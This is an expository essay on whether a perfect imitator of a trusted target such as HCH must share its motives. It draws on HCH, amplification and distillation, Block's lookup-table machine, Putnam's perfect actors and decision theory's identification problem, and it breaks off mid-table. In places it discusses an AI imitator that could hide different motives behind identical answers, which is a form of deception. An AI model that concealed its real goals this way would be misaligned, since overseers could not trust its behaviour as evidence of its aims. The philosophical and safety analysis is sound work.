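# Lookup tables, perfect imitators and whether matching behaviour implies shared motives

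## The imitator, the system it copies and the meaning of a perfect match

Two systems can give the same answer to every possible question and still arrive at their answers in completely different ways. Whether two such systems must also have the same goals and reasons is disputed in the philosophy of mind and in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make artificial systems act as people intend. In philosophy, the question arose in arguments over whether behaviour alone could show that a thing has a mind. The best-known example is Ned Block's imaginary machine that holds a conversation by looking up stored replies. The question arises in alignment because some researchers propose training a model to give the same answers as a system whose motives they trust, usually an idealised arrangement of people called HCH. A model that always gave HCH's answers might have acquired the motives of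 the people in the arrangement or only their answers.

The *target* is the system that someone wants to copy, here usually HCH. The *imitator* is the system built or trained to give the same answers as the target. A *motive* is a goal or reason that explains why a system acts as it does. The main views disagree about what it takes to have a motive, so this definition leaves that question open for now.

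### Humans consulting HCH

HCH stands for "humans consulting HCH", an acronym that contains itself. Paul Christiano (2018) defined it in *Humans Consulting HCH*, a short post he first published in 2016, using a man named Hugh and a question-answering machine. When Hugh receives a question, he may ask the machine questions of his own before he answers. The machine answers each of these exactly as Hugh would if he too had the machine. In effect, Hugh is consulting another Hugh with a machine, who can consult a further Hugh, and so on.

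A commenter called Vaniver worked through an example. Hugh receives a mathematical conjecture that he cannot prove, but he sees that he could prove it if he had three lemmas, so he puts each lemma to the machine as a separate question. A copy of Hugh works only on the first lemma, finds it too hard and splits it again. A copy one level further down receives a piece small enough to prove directly, and proves it. Each copy then combines the answers to its own sub-questions and returns the result to the copy that asked.

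This works only if the questions keep getting smaller. If Hugh passed every question on unchanged, the chain would never end and nobody would do any work. Another commenter, cousin_it, pointed out that several different sets of answers might all satisfy the definition. Suppose that some "universal answer" brainwashes any Hugh who reads it into returning that same answer. A tree in which every copy returns it would fit the definition, and so might a tree of sensible people. Christiano agreed that where the chain of questions has no end, specifying Hugh does not specify HCH. An imitator can match a target only if the target has one definite set of answers, so it is safest to picture an HCH of limited depth, in which the copies on the lowest level have no machine. Each level's behaviour then depends only on the level below it, so the whole tree behaves in exactly one way.

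Christiano proposed HCH as the best precise specification he knew of "a human's enlightened judgment", though he granted that it had plenty of problems. Nobody can run it. When cousin_it asked about a tree with ten levels, in which each person has a day to think and may ask ten questions, Christiano guessed that it could get roughly from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, at least with a slightly stronger version of the model. He added that most people were less optimistic. That tree contains about 1.1 billion copies of Hugh, whose working days add up to some three million years, and each copy would have to be frozen in time while any copies below him worked.

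### Amplification and distillation

Since the tree can't be built in practice, the proposal is to train a model that gives the tree's answers directly. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes the construction with an operator called Amp. Amp(M) is the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to a model M. This step is called *amplification* because a human with helpers can do more than either could alone. The next step is *distillation*, which means training one model to reproduce the answers of a slower or larger system. Here the trainer adjusts M until it gives in a single step the answers that Amp(M) produced laboriously. The human then uses the improved M as a better helper, and the cycle repeats.

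Unrolling the cycle shows where the tree comes from. The starting model M₀ answers at random, so a human with M₀ at hand does about as well as a human alone. Distillation therefore yields a model M₁ that answers like an unaided human. Amp(M₁) is a human whose helpers answer like humans, which is a tree of two levels, and M₂ learns to imitate that. If every distillation were perfect, the model after n rounds would give the answers of a tree n levels deep. A critique of the scheme, *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, puts the recursion in one line:

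Aₙ₊₁ = Distil(Amplify(H, Aₙ))

where H is the human and Aₙ the model after n rounds. If the sequence settles down, it settles on a model whose answers amplification no longer changes, so that M = Amp(M). That is the definition of HCH over again, with M in the place of Hugh's machine. Hubinger adds in a footnote what it would take to get there: a perfect predictor over all possible inputs, hence infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time.

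*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) reports small-scale experiments in which an expert breaks a question into sub-questions one at a time, the current model answers each, and the expert combines the answers. A second model learns to predict the expert's choices, which makes it easy to generate many more question-and-answer pairs, and the main model then trains on those pairs. The tasks were five toy problems, including applying a permutation of 64 items up to 64 times and finding the distance between two points in a network. The model learned them almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved examples. However, the expert was a hand-written algorithm, so the results are not evidence that people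 can split real problems in this way, as the paper acknowledges.

This design splits problems into sub-questions only while the training data are being made. Nothing in the finished model has to correspond to Hugh, his copies or the messages between them. Christiano and colleagues expected that the learned procedure would generally not mirror the tree, and that the model might learn shortcuts that treat a problem as a whole. They saw this as an advantage, because solving the pieces separately can be very inefficient. This bears on motives because the imitator and its target may reach the same answers in different ways, even when training goes exactly to plan.

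Christiano's post also warns about which target a real model would approximate. Let P be a prediction algorithm. HCHᴾ is P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ, so P's mistakes enter at every level and can accumulate. P's prediction of HCH is a single guess at what the ideal tree would say. Christiano calls these "totally different" and expects HCHᴾ to predict less well but to be easier to build. If P were flawless, the two would be the same. From here on, the target is the ideal tree.

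### Every query and the sampled ones

A *query* is one input together with whatever conversation came before it. "Why?" as an opening line and "Why?" at the end of a long quarrel are different queries, and one would expect different answers to them. Let Q be the set of all possible queries. The target T can then be treated as a function that assigns to each query q a probability distribution T(· | q) over answers, and the imitator M as another function of the same type. The probabilities are there because people do not always answer the same question in the same words; a system that never varies simply puts probability 1 on one answer. M is a *perfect match* for T when

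M(a | q) = T(a | q) for every query q in Q and every answer a.

Because each query includes the conversation so far, the condition extends to whole conversations. The probability of a series of replies, given what the other party says, is the product of the probabilities of the individual replies, so if those all match, the product matches too. Follow-up questions therefore could not distinguish the imitator from the system it copies by their answers.

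Training measures something much weaker. The trainer draws queries from a distribution D, compares M with T on those, and adjusts M so as to lower an average penalty, typically

L(M) = E[ −log M(a | q) ], with q drawn from D and a drawn from T(· | q).

This penalty is at its minimum exactly when M gives T's probabilities on every query that D can produce. Queries that D never produces do not affect it, and rare ones hardly do. In practice the trainer has only a finite sample from D. Suppose that both systems give fixed answers and that they disagree on one query in a million. A test on 100,000 random queries would then show no disagreement about 90 per cent of the time, since (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905. Larger tests would catch more disagreements but could not rule them all out, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words gives about 10⁹⁴ possible twenty-word queries, most of them gibberish. Christiano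 and colleagues point out a further requirement specific to amplification, which is that D must cover both the questions people care about and all the sub-questions that come up in answering them.

Nobody will ever observe a perfect match between a trained model and HCH, but there is a good reason to assume one when asking the philosophical question. A model that agrees with HCH on every tested query and then behaves badly in use has failed to match HCH, so its bad behaviour is not evidence about whether matching systems share their motives. Assuming agreement on every query excludes such cases and leaves the question of whether two systems that always give the same answers can have different motives.

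### Two tic-tac-toe players

HCH is too large to inspect, but the tic-tac-toe example in Rohin Shah's essay *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* is small enough to check in full. It has two players. The search player works out the best move by minimax, a method that assumes each side will choose whatever is best for itself. The table player looks up its move in a list that covers every position. Legal play can produce 5,478 positions, counting the empty board and 958 finished games, so the list needs a move for 4,520 of them. At fifty lines to a page, it would fill about ninety pages.

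Take the following position, with X to move and the empty squares marked by their numbers:

```
 X | X | 3
---+---+---
 O | O | 6
---+---+---
 X | O | 9
```

The search player scores a win for X as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. It follows each move to the end of the game, assuming that O always plays for the lowest score.

| X's move | What can follow | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | X completes the top row and wins | +1 |
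| 6 | O takes 3 and the game is drawn (0), or O takes 9 and X wins at 3 (+1); O prefers the draw | 0 |
| 9 | O takes 6 and wins (−1), or O takes 3 and the game is drawn (0); O prefers the win | −1 |

The highest score is +1, so the search player moves to 3. The table player turns the board into the string XX-OO-XO-, finds that string in the list and reads the entry beside it, which is also 3. It doesn't compare moves or consider replies.

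The search player and the table could both play faultlessly and still choose different moves, since all nine opening moves on the empty board lead to a draw under correct play. They will match if both always take the lowest-numbered square among equally good ones. If the search player chose at random among those squares, the table would have to hold probabilities. With the fixed rule, each position counts as one query, and a patient person could check the match on all 4,520 of them.

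Shah's intuition is that the search player looks as if it is "trying to win" and the table player does not. The two would also behave differently if the rules of the game changed, but the queries defined here don't include new rules. Somebody had to fill in the table, most easily by running minimax on every position, and a commenter suggested that the goal-directed behaviour lies in that step. One reply was that these moves were indeed selected from all the possible ones according to some goal, but that the goal need not be inside the player.

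### No motive and a different motive

An imitator could fail to share its target's motives because it has no motives at all. If Shah's intuition is right, the table player is an example, since it does not want to win or want anything else.

The imitator could also have motives of its own. Imagine a third player, a woman who dislikes tic-tac-toe but works out the minimax move each time because a sponsor pays her to play exactly as the search player would. Her motive is to earn the money, not to win. When philosophers talk about a *perfect actor*, a system that behaves exactly as if it had a motive it lacks, they usually have somebody like her in mind. Hubinger makes a similar distinction between models trained by amplification. Some choose their output by a fixed standard, such as closeness to what HCH would say, while others choose it for the consequences it will have.

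A perfect imitator might have no motives, or it might have different motives from the system it copies. These possibilities need separate arguments, because showing that a lookup table has no goals doesn't show that a thinking imitator could have the wrong ones. They also carry different risks, since a system without motives has no goals of its own to pursue. Both assume that the copied system has motives to share, which is open to doubt for HCH, a tree of people with no single person in charge of the whole.

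Psychologism, Block's name for the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it, allows a perfect imitator to have no motives at all. On the perfect-actor view, an imitator could have quite different motives from the system it copies and still never give a different answer. Interpretivists hold that a system wants whatever the best interpretation of its behaviour attributes to it, so two systems whose behaviour never differs must have the same wants. Input-output functionalists agree that the wants must be the same, because they think the mapping from inputs to outputs fixes the mental states. Causal-role functionalists identify motives with inner states picked out by their causes and effects, including their effects on one another, so for them whether the two systems share motives depends on what happens between the query and the answer.

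On a more practical view, an imitator that gives the same answers as its target on every query is as safe as the target, whatever its motives or inner workings, because the same answers have the same effects. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) defend a related claim about systems that people could actually train. They consider six arguments that a sufficiently advanced learner trained to imitate humans would threaten humanity with extinction, including one by Christiano and another by Hubinger and co-authors, and explain why they think each fails.

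## The lookup-table argument that inner processing matters

The tic-tac-toe table never makes a bad move, yet few people would say that it wants to win. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block similarly argued that a machine that only looks up stored replies would have no intelligence, even if it answered any remark as sensibly as a person does. If he is right, psychologism is true, because two systems can be alike in everything they do, and everything they would have done in response to other remarks, while only one of them thinks.

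Block uses "intelligent" to mean having thought or reason, so a slow-witted person counts just as a genius does. He was arguing against behaviourists, who held that having a mind consists in behaving, or being ready to behave, in certain ways. Most philosophers already considered the existing objections to behaviourism decisive. Block thought one version survived them, and he made that version as strong as he could before attacking it.

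### From a test to a capacity

Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, imagined a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to tell which is which. The crudest account of intelligence based on this game defines being intelligent as passing the test, which makes the test infallible by definition. If a machine fails because a cable has come loose, it makes no sense to ask whether it was intelligent anyway, and a machine that passes by luck counts as intelligent.

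Block therefore replaces passing with a disposition to pass. A disposition is a fact about what a system would do in given circumstances, so a single test result is only evidence for it. A machine may have the disposition and fail once, or lack it and pass by accident.

This still leaves too much to the judge. An expert might recognise an intelligent machine by its mechanical style and mark it down, and a naive judge might be fooled by a trick. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychiatrist by searching each remark for ranked key words. It would answer "My father is afraid of everybody" with a stock question about fathers, because "father" outranked "everybody". Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Asking the judge whether the machine is as intelligent as an average person would not help, because intelligence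 would then depend on somebody's judgement of it.

So Block removes the judge. He doubts that anyone can define a "sensible" reply without relying on mental notions, but he grants it for the sake of argument and calls this an enormous concession to the behaviourist. Intelligence, or strictly conversational intelligence, becomes the disposition to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, "whatever they may be". The definition therefore covers every remark that someone might have made as well as those that someone did make, so it doesn't depend on anyone thinking up hard questions. In the same way, a perfect match covers every possible query, not just a sample.

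The older objections to behaviourism still have some force against this definition. Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach pointed out that what people do depends on all their mental states together. Someone who wants an ice cream cone will take one only if she knows what it is, and may still refuse if accepting it would put her under an obligation. Hilary Putnam imagined perfect actors who are in pain and never show it. Paralysed people also have minds, though they cannot act. Each of these cases has a parallel for intelligence, such as a machine that believes it is better off seeming stupid, so something can be intelligent without having the disposition.

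However, none of them shows that the disposition is insufficient for intelligence. An actor can pretend to be in pain without feeling any, but it is hard to see how something unintelligent could fake intelligence perfectly to everyone.

Block's last change deals with the cases that remain. In place of a disposition he puts a capacity, and he sketches the difference between them as a difference between two kinds of conditional statement:

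- disposition: if input i occurs, the system gives output o
- capacity: if the system is in internal state s and input i occurs, it gives output o

For a paralysed person, s includes working muscles, and for the machine that hides its intelligence, s includes a belief that acting intelligently is in its interest. Both have the capacity to reply sensibly even though neither exercises it. The behaviourist can describe these inner states in physiological terms without mentioning beliefs, though Block grants that many behaviourists would think even this concedes too much. None of the standard objections refutes the resulting view, which Block calls the neo-Turing Test conception of intelligence. It defines intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

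### The machine and Aunt Bertha

The machine is meant to have this capacity without being intelligent. Suppose the conversation lasts an hour. A keyboard has a finite number of keys and typing speed is limited, so only a finite number of strings of sentences could be typed in that time. Block calls a string sensible if it reads as a conversation in which the second speaker makes sense throughout. The first speaker may type gibberish, as long as the second responds to it reasonably. A very large, clever and well-funded team could in principle list all the sensible strings.

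The machine has this list on tape. When the judge types a sentence A, it finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types that string's second sentence, B. When the judge replies with C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. It continues this way until the hour is over.

The other version of the machine searches a tree. The programmers write one reply to each possible opening remark. Under each reply they list everything the judge could type next, write one reply to each of those, and continue until the test's time runs out. Each conversation is one path down the tree. If the judge had three turns and could choose among only ten remarks at each, the tree would hold 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 replies. A list of strings that allowed two sensible replies to each remark would need 20³ = 8,000 strings of six sentences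 each, many with the same beginnings.

Block suggests that the programmers keep the replies consistent by writing what his Aunt Bertha would say if her nephew had brought her to the teletype and asked her to answer silly questions for a while. Block (1995) retells the story with an Aunt Bubbles in *The mind as the software of the brain*. When the judge asks her to explain general relativity, she recommends her nephew, saying "he's the professor". When the judge types meaningless letters, she says her nephew warned her about weird messages.

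Block, posting on an online forum as NedBlock (2010), pointed out that the programmers don't have to guess what a judge will think of. A list of every sequence of letters that fits into the hour will include a description of a laser, and also descriptions of similar devices that would break the laws of physics. The programmers only have to respond to each one as an intelligent person would.

If its programmers do their work properly, the machine can reply sensibly to anything, so it is intelligent according to the neo-Turing Test conception. Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that the capacity to reply sensibly is not sufficient for intelligence, and that psychologism is true, because the way the machine arrives at its replies disqualifies it.

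The argument extends beyond typed conversation. Block imagines Martians whose eyes send the brain black-and-white pictures made of dots, like newspaper photographs. Nobody would call them stupid for that, but there are only finitely many such pictures, and so finitely many sequences of them in a given time. Programmers could in principle list those sequences too and store a movement for each. The resulting robot would act as intelligently as a person in every situation by looking up what to do.

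Block also uses Martians to show that his view allows thinking things to work differently from people. Suppose that humans and Martians trade, enjoy each other's films and write for each other's journals, and that psychologists then discover that their minds work differently. One species might reason directly in sentences of its own language, while the other first translates them into a logical notation. Block says that denying the Martians' intelligence on those grounds would be "crude human chauvinism". Psychologism requires only that at least one kind of processing never amounts to intelligence, however good the results.

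He admits that although the machine talks like a sensible person, he hasn't shown that it could answer exactly as a particular person would. He suggests having the programmers work out Aunt Bertha's replies from a psychological or physiological theory of her. This version is the relevant one for imitators. If the tape held HCH's answer to every query, or HCH's probabilities where its answers vary, the lookup-table machine would match HCH perfectly.

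### Whose intelligence the replies display

An obvious objection is that the argument would deny intelligence to every machine, since people build them all and could be credited with whatever they do. Block replies that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, just as children do even though their parents raised them. His machine is different because the programmers thought of each reply individually, so a clever pun would show the cleverness of the programmer who thought of it.

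Another objection is that Block has changed the meaning of "intelligence", since people ordinarily judge it by what someone can do and he also asks about what happens inside. He answers with a chess player who takes on two grandmasters at once, playing second against one and first against the other. The player copies the first grandmaster's move onto the second board and carries the second grandmaster's reply back to the first, so the grandmasters are really playing each other. Anyone watching would think the player a genius until they learned how he did it and that he had read about the trick in a comic book. People then withdraw their admiration without thinking that they have redefined intelligence, so the ordinary concept already allows performance to mislead.

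A two-way radio with an intelligent person at the other end also gives sensible replies. Like Block's machine, it passes on somebody else's intelligence, but the radio has no capacity to reply, because the person has to hear each question before answering. The programmers of Block's machine put everything they contribute on its tape before the conversation with the judge begins, so the machine itself has the capacity to reply and is a case the behaviourist has to explain. A similar case is a man with a photographic memory who learns a set of Chinese replies by heart without understanding any Chinese.

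Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, thinks this difference between the radio and the tape is too small to matter. Actors could stay one remark ahead of the judge by recording a reply to everything the judge might say next. The judge would plainly still be talking to the actors, with a short delay. The actors could then stay two remarks ahead, then three, and so on until they had recorded the whole tree of possible conversations in advance. McDermott finds no step at which the recording stops conveying the actors' thinking, so he would disqualify a table made this way, as one would a hidden radio.

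This objection applies to the way people fill the tape, but Block's argument doesn't depend on that. He says in a footnote that the machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it. Its replies would then not come from any authors or actors. He considers it unintelligent because its processing is "of the most elementary sort". McDermott accepts that a table might conceivably come about by chance, so his objection to the actors doesn't cover that case, and he has to answer it another way.

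### The number of strings and the time limit

The table is absurdly large. The psychologist George Miller estimated that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words. Block supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allows a hundred such sentences to an hour's conversation. That gives

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings,

far more than the number of particles in the universe. A tree is smaller, since it needs only one reply to each sequence of the judge's remarks, but with fifty remarks from the judge it would still have around (10¹⁵)⁵⁰ = 10⁷⁵⁰ of them. These figures are low because a judge may also type nonsense. McDermott's own estimate, which allows for much longer remarks, comes to more than 10¹⁷'⁰⁰⁰ entries.

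Block answers that he only needs the machine to be logically possible. Behaviourists offered their account as an analysis of what intelligence is, and a single conceivable counterexample refutes an analysis. He argued in 1995 that if intelligence just is the ability to pass the test, an unintelligent machine that passes should be as impossible as a married bachelor, under any laws of physics.

Block argues that physics rules out the lookup table, because it limits how much a given space can store. This is his reply to the objection that the link between intelligence and sensible replies is a law of human psychology. He imagines a place where matter is infinitely divisible and creatures the size of electrons write the tape. The laws of human psychology could be the same there as here, and the machine would still reply sensibly without thinking.

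In 1956, in the preface to *Automata Studies*, a volume they edited, Claude Shannon and John McCarthy objected to Turing's test that one could design a machine with a complete set of responses to all possible inputs, which "merely looks up in a 'dictionary' the appropriate response". Such a machine would pass the test but would not fit the usual idea of thinking. In his introduction to a 2004 reprint of Turing's paper, Jack Copeland says he thinks the objection shows only that in some possible world, very unlike this one, something passes the test and doesn't think. Turing offered a criterion for thinking and denied that he was giving a definition, so he needed the test to be reliable only in the actual world.

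This defends Turing, but not a behaviourist who says that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly. The claim that a perfect match guarantees shared motives is also a claim about what must be so, and one possible exception is enough to refute it. The table's size does matter to the narrower question about imitators that people could actually build.

Another objection is that any given table runs out at some point, whereas the test could go on for an unannounced length of time. Block points out that people have limits too, since few could keep up a ninety-year test and none could last five hundred years. The objector may reply that people have an unlimited ability which only death, boredom and limited memory cut short, much as linguists say that a speaker could in principle understand a sentence of any length. Block agrees, but says that stating this idealisation requires separating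 a person's language mechanisms from memory and motivation, and imagining the latter improved while the former stay the same. A behaviourist can't appeal to components of the mind, so the objection can't be used to defend behaviourism.

A finite table could copy HCH in every case if each person in the tree has a fixed amount of time to answer. Each person could then read only up to a certain length of a query, and anything beyond that would not affect the answer.

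### Dennett's amendment and the simulators

The philosopher Daniel Dennett raised the most serious objection in 1978, in response to an early version of the paper at a conference. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, had described the task of intelligence as averting an exponential explosion of search, in which every further step multiplies the work. If each step multiplies it by ten, three steps need a thousand times the resources. On the amended account, to be intelligent is to be able to reply sensibly without letting this happen. This excludes the table because its store is enormous. Dennett told Block that he accepted the account in this form.

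Block first responds that the amendment concedes his point. It makes intelligence depend on how a system arrives at its replies, even if the condition is mild, so it is a form of psychologism. That seems right, because anyone who adopts the amended account can no longer say that two systems with the same answers must be alike in intelligence.

He then poses a dilemma about what it means to avert an explosion. If it means postponing the explosion, so that a method's demands stay within the available resources for as long as the conversation lasts, then some version of his machine might manage that with a smaller vocabulary and some of ELIZA's tricks, and it would count as intelligent. If it means avoiding the explosion altogether, then people might not count as intelligent, because the human mind may itself use methods that would explode if a task were long enough.

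The second half of the dilemma is stronger than the first. A table small enough to exist must leave out most conversations, and Block only conjectures that tricks could handle the rest. McDermott doubts it. Suppose the judge says "My name is Pradeep" and asks about it later. A pure table needs a separate branch for every name. Storing the name and inserting it when needed would merge these branches, but each such improvement turns the table into an ordinary program, and nobody has shown that a short list of them would be enough. Dennett could therefore insist on the weaker reading and still exclude the table, but only by appealing to its inner workings, which the behaviourist wanted to ignore.

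Block's other worry is that the amendment deals with one counterexample while leaving room for more. He describes three:

- One machine starts from the position, velocity and charge of every particle in your body and calculates how they move when light from a screen reaches your eyes. It uses the result to control a robot.
- Another does the same with a theory of the brain and the present state of each of your neurons.
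- The last uses a psychological theory, together with the present state of each of your mental mechanisms.

The robot would behave as you would in any situation. None of these machines needs a search that grows exponentially, because continuing for another year only requires solving the same equations again. Yet Block doubts that any of them thinks. While you are doing philosophy, the first machine is calculating the paths of particles in order to mimic you.

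To strengthen the intuition, he puts a small man in the robot's head. The man speaks only Chinese and has a manual, also in Chinese, that describes your psychology. Somebody asks the robot who its favourite philosopher is. The man receives a description of the sounds, works out from the manual that you would make the noise "Heraclitus", and has the robot make it. The man understands neither the question nor the answer.

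The conclusion that these simulators are unintelligent is much less secure than the same conclusion about the table. Block calls them only "arguably" unintelligent and leaves the argument unfinished. In a footnote he warns that intuitions about little people inside heads are easy to manipulate, and he would count some such systems as intelligent. A simulation of your neurons goes through a state for each state of your brain, in the same order, and each state causes the next, while the table has no such sequence. This matters for a trained imitator of HCH, which might produce its answers by modelling what Hugh would think. It would then be closer to the simulators than to the table, and Block's firm conclusion about the table would not carry over to it.

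### Whether the fault lies in the replies

Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and Psychologism*, agrees that the machine has no intelligence but disputes the reason. He thinks the nature of its linguistic behaviour disqualifies it, and that its inner processes are irrelevant. He even claims that the example supports a version of behaviourism, and he agrees with Wittgenstein's remark that, as far as psychology is concerned, there may be chaos inside. He compares the machine to a man who woos a lover by repeating fine romantic poetry that somebody else whispers to him, rather than composing it himself.

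The comparison is fair, but it works only if "behaviour" covers more than the words produced. The suitor and a real poet might say exactly the same lines, but the lines come from different places, and a record of queries and answers doesn't include that. So even if Ben-Yami is right, two systems can match on every query and differ in what they are doing when they speak. His diagnosis also has trouble with Block's accidental machine, since nobody is whispering lines to it. He could say that its sounds are not speech, but it is hard to see what would disqualify them except the way the machine produces them.

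McDermott goes further than Ben-Yami and denies that the machine is obviously unintelligent. Suppose a program really does model Aunt Bertha's mind, we are willing to credit it with beliefs, and it runs for at most an hour. It can pass through only a finite number of states, so we can draw each state as a point, with an arrow leading from it for each thing the judge might type. This drawing is Block's tree. A mechanical procedure could therefore turn the program into the table without any writers and without changing any replies. McDermott argues that we should grant the table any mental states we grant the original program, because the table is only an "optimized" version of it. He suggests that people feel sure the machine is stupid because they look at the tiny program that does the searching when they should consider the table as a whole.

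This objection is better than the one about size, because it explains how the table could be produced without relying on anyone's intelligence at the time of writing. But it assumes that the conversion preserves mental states as well as replies. A tic-tac-toe table filled in by minimax keeps all of the search player's moves but none of its comparisons between them. If thinking consists of steps like those comparisons, the conversion has removed it; otherwise, McDermott may be right. Block never says exactly what thinking requires, so he can't show that the table lacks it and has to rely on the reader finding the case clear.

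### From a lack of intelligence to a lack of motives

Block acknowledges that he gives no positive account of the processing that intelligence requires. He says the machine lacks a certain "richness" of processing, which he thinks may have something to do with applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving, and he wishes he could say more. He compares himself to someone who refutes a definition of life by pointing out that it would make paper clips alive, which one can do without knowing what life is. This defends the refutation well. But although the argument counts the table as unintelligent and people as intelligent, it gives no test for other systems, such as a neural network that gave HCH's answers, which would be neither a bare lookup nor a human brain. Block also doubts that all unintelligent imitators share any interesting type of processing.

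His conclusion is also about intelligence, but the dispute over imitators is about motives. He connects the two in a footnote, where he says that the machine "has no mental states". If that is true, and motives are mental states, the table has no motives, and it could match HCH on every query without sharing any of the goals or reasons of the people in the tree.

But the claim that the table has no mental states is stronger than the claim that it has no intelligence. Block mentions a plausible view that being intelligent means having beliefs, desires and other states that change one another in the right ways. On that view, something could have a few desires and still not be intelligent, because those desires never affect anything else in its mind. In his 1995 paper he also distinguishes intelligence from intentionality, the property beliefs and desires have of being about something. Many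 writers accept that something can have intentionality without intelligence, and McCarthy held that even a thermostat has intentionality, because it represents and controls the temperature. Someone who agrees with him may not be willing to say that the table wants nothing merely because it cannot think.

The same paper gives some support to the stronger claim. Block distinguishes original intentionality from the derived kind that words on a page have, which depends on the people who use them. If the table prints "I'd like to go home now", the sentence is about going home because the programmers wrote it in English as something Aunt Bertha would say. Nothing in the machine uses the idea of home or acts differently because of a wish to be there. That is a good reason to deny that the table has the wish it reports. The argument concerns how the sentence functions inside the machine, and one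 could accept it without having any view about intelligence.

Even if we grant that step, the table is not a perfect actor, as Block himself notes, because it has no desires that could lead it to play a part.

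## The argument that different motives can produce identical behaviour

The lookup table is an extreme case, since it has no motives to compare with those of the system it copies. An older argument doesn't rely on it. Block thought that the standard objections to behaviourism decisively refute its accounts of belief, desire and pain, although they don't refute its account of intelligence. If he was right, systems that do think and want things had already given us reason to doubt that matching behaviour guarantees matching motives.

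### Why a desire has no behaviour of its own

Chisholm and Geach's point about the ice cream cone also implies that behaviourist definitions are circular. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a desire to stay dry will lead you to carry an umbrella only if you believe that it might rain, and that belief will lead you to carry one only if you want to stay dry. A definition of either state in terms of the behaviour it produces therefore has to mention the other.

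Schlosser argues in *Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable* that behaviourists can avoid circular definitions of mental states by borrowing a functionalist method, which replaces the names of those states with variables. To be in pain is then to have some inner state that bodily damage tends to cause, and that tends to cause wincing and two other inner states. Those two states are a desire for relief and a belief about how to get it, but the definition doesn't use those words. The method needs inner states that act on one another, so Schlosser lets the behaviourist refer to the causal basis of a disposition, as the molecular structure of a glass is the basis of its fragility. This avoids the circularity, but it doesn't justify inferring shared motives from shared behaviour, because two systems could have the same dispositions with different causal bases.

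If behaviour comes from combinations of mental states, different combinations might produce the same behaviour. One man carries an umbrella because he expects rain and hates getting wet, and another because he expects sun and burns easily. This pair is easy to separate, since a forecast of rain without any sun would leave only the first man carrying his. For a perfect match, the differences between two minds would have to cancel out on every query. Block gives the recipe in a footnote:

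- one system has mental state x and ordinary preferences
- the other lacks x and gives infinite weight to seeming to have x

### Putnam's perfect actors

Putnam's *Brains and Behavior* (1965) describes imaginary people called super-spartans, who feel pain and dislike it as much as anyone but have trained themselves, for ideological reasons, never to wince or scream. They still say, in a pleasant voice, that they are in agony. After a very long time their society gives up even these reports, and its members, now super-super-spartans, pretend not to know the word "pain" or what it refers to. One of them may be thinking that he will scream if the pain lasts another minute, and that he mustn't because it would disgrace his family, but nothing he says or does distinguishes him from somebody who has never felt pain.

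A super-super-spartan in pain wants it to stop, but he wants even more to hide it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the behaviourist can't account for him with a physical exception like the one for paralysed people, because the exception would have to mention what super-super-spartans believe and want.

Putnam thinks behaviourism confuses causes with their effects. He compares pain to a disease. When researchers discovered that a virus caused polio, doctors concluded that some patients with all the symptoms had never had it. The word "polio" had always referred to whatever normally produced those symptoms, so its meaning had not changed. In the same way, he says, pains are normally the causes of certain responses.

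Putnam's example needs a stricter condition to cover a perfect match in behaviour. He imagines converting a super-spartan to our own ideology, after which the man winces like anyone else and reports that his earlier pains were just as intense. If a visitor could convert a super-super-spartan in the same way, he would respond differently to the visitor's arguments than a person without pain would. The example of the woman whom a sponsor pays to play tic-tac-toe has the same problem, because she would stop if somebody could tell her that the sponsor had gone bankrupt. A perfect actor therefore needs a reason for acting that no possible conversation can remove. This condition is demanding but not contradictory, and Block's "infinite weight" is one way to meet it.

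### Different beliefs and desires, same choices

A perfect actor has to keep pretending, but decision theory has examples of pairs of agents who make the same choices without pretending, each doing what seems best to it.

Suppose that an agent doesn't know which of several states of the world is the true one. It gives state s the probability p(s). An act f leads to the consequence f(s) if s is true, and uₛ measures how much the agent values consequences in that state. The same sum of money may be worth more to it in one state than in another. The agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility:

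Σ p(s) · uₛ(f(s))

Now take any other probabilities q that are positive wherever p is, and define new utilities

vₛ = uₛ · p(s)/q(s).

An agent with beliefs q and utilities v assigns to f the value

Σ q(s) · vₛ(f(s)) = Σ q(s) · [p(s)/q(s)] · uₛ(f(s)) = Σ p(s) · uₛ(f(s)).

The q's cancel, so every act keeps the value it had and the two agents make the same choices. Economists call this the identification problem. Leonard Savage, who founded much of the theory, admitted in a letter that the problem was serious and said he would live with it until something better turned up.

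*Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) gives the example of a woman whose husband is paralysed and may or may not recover. She is indifferent to an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If money is worth the same to her either way, she must put his chance of recovery at 90 per cent. But she may value money more if he recovers and they can spend it together. If she would value it three times as much in that case, the same indifference implies that she puts his chance of recovery at 75 per cent.

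Imagine two women, one of each kind. The first has a utility of 1 per thousand dollars whether or not her husband recovers. The recipe gives the second a utility of 0.9/0.75 = 1.2 per thousand dollars if her husband recovers and 0.1/0.25 = 0.4 if he doesn't. Suppose the premium falls to $8,000, so that each woman would lose $8,000 if her husband recovers and gain $92,000 if he doesn't.

| | If he recovers | If he stays paralysed | Expected value |
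|---|---|---|---|
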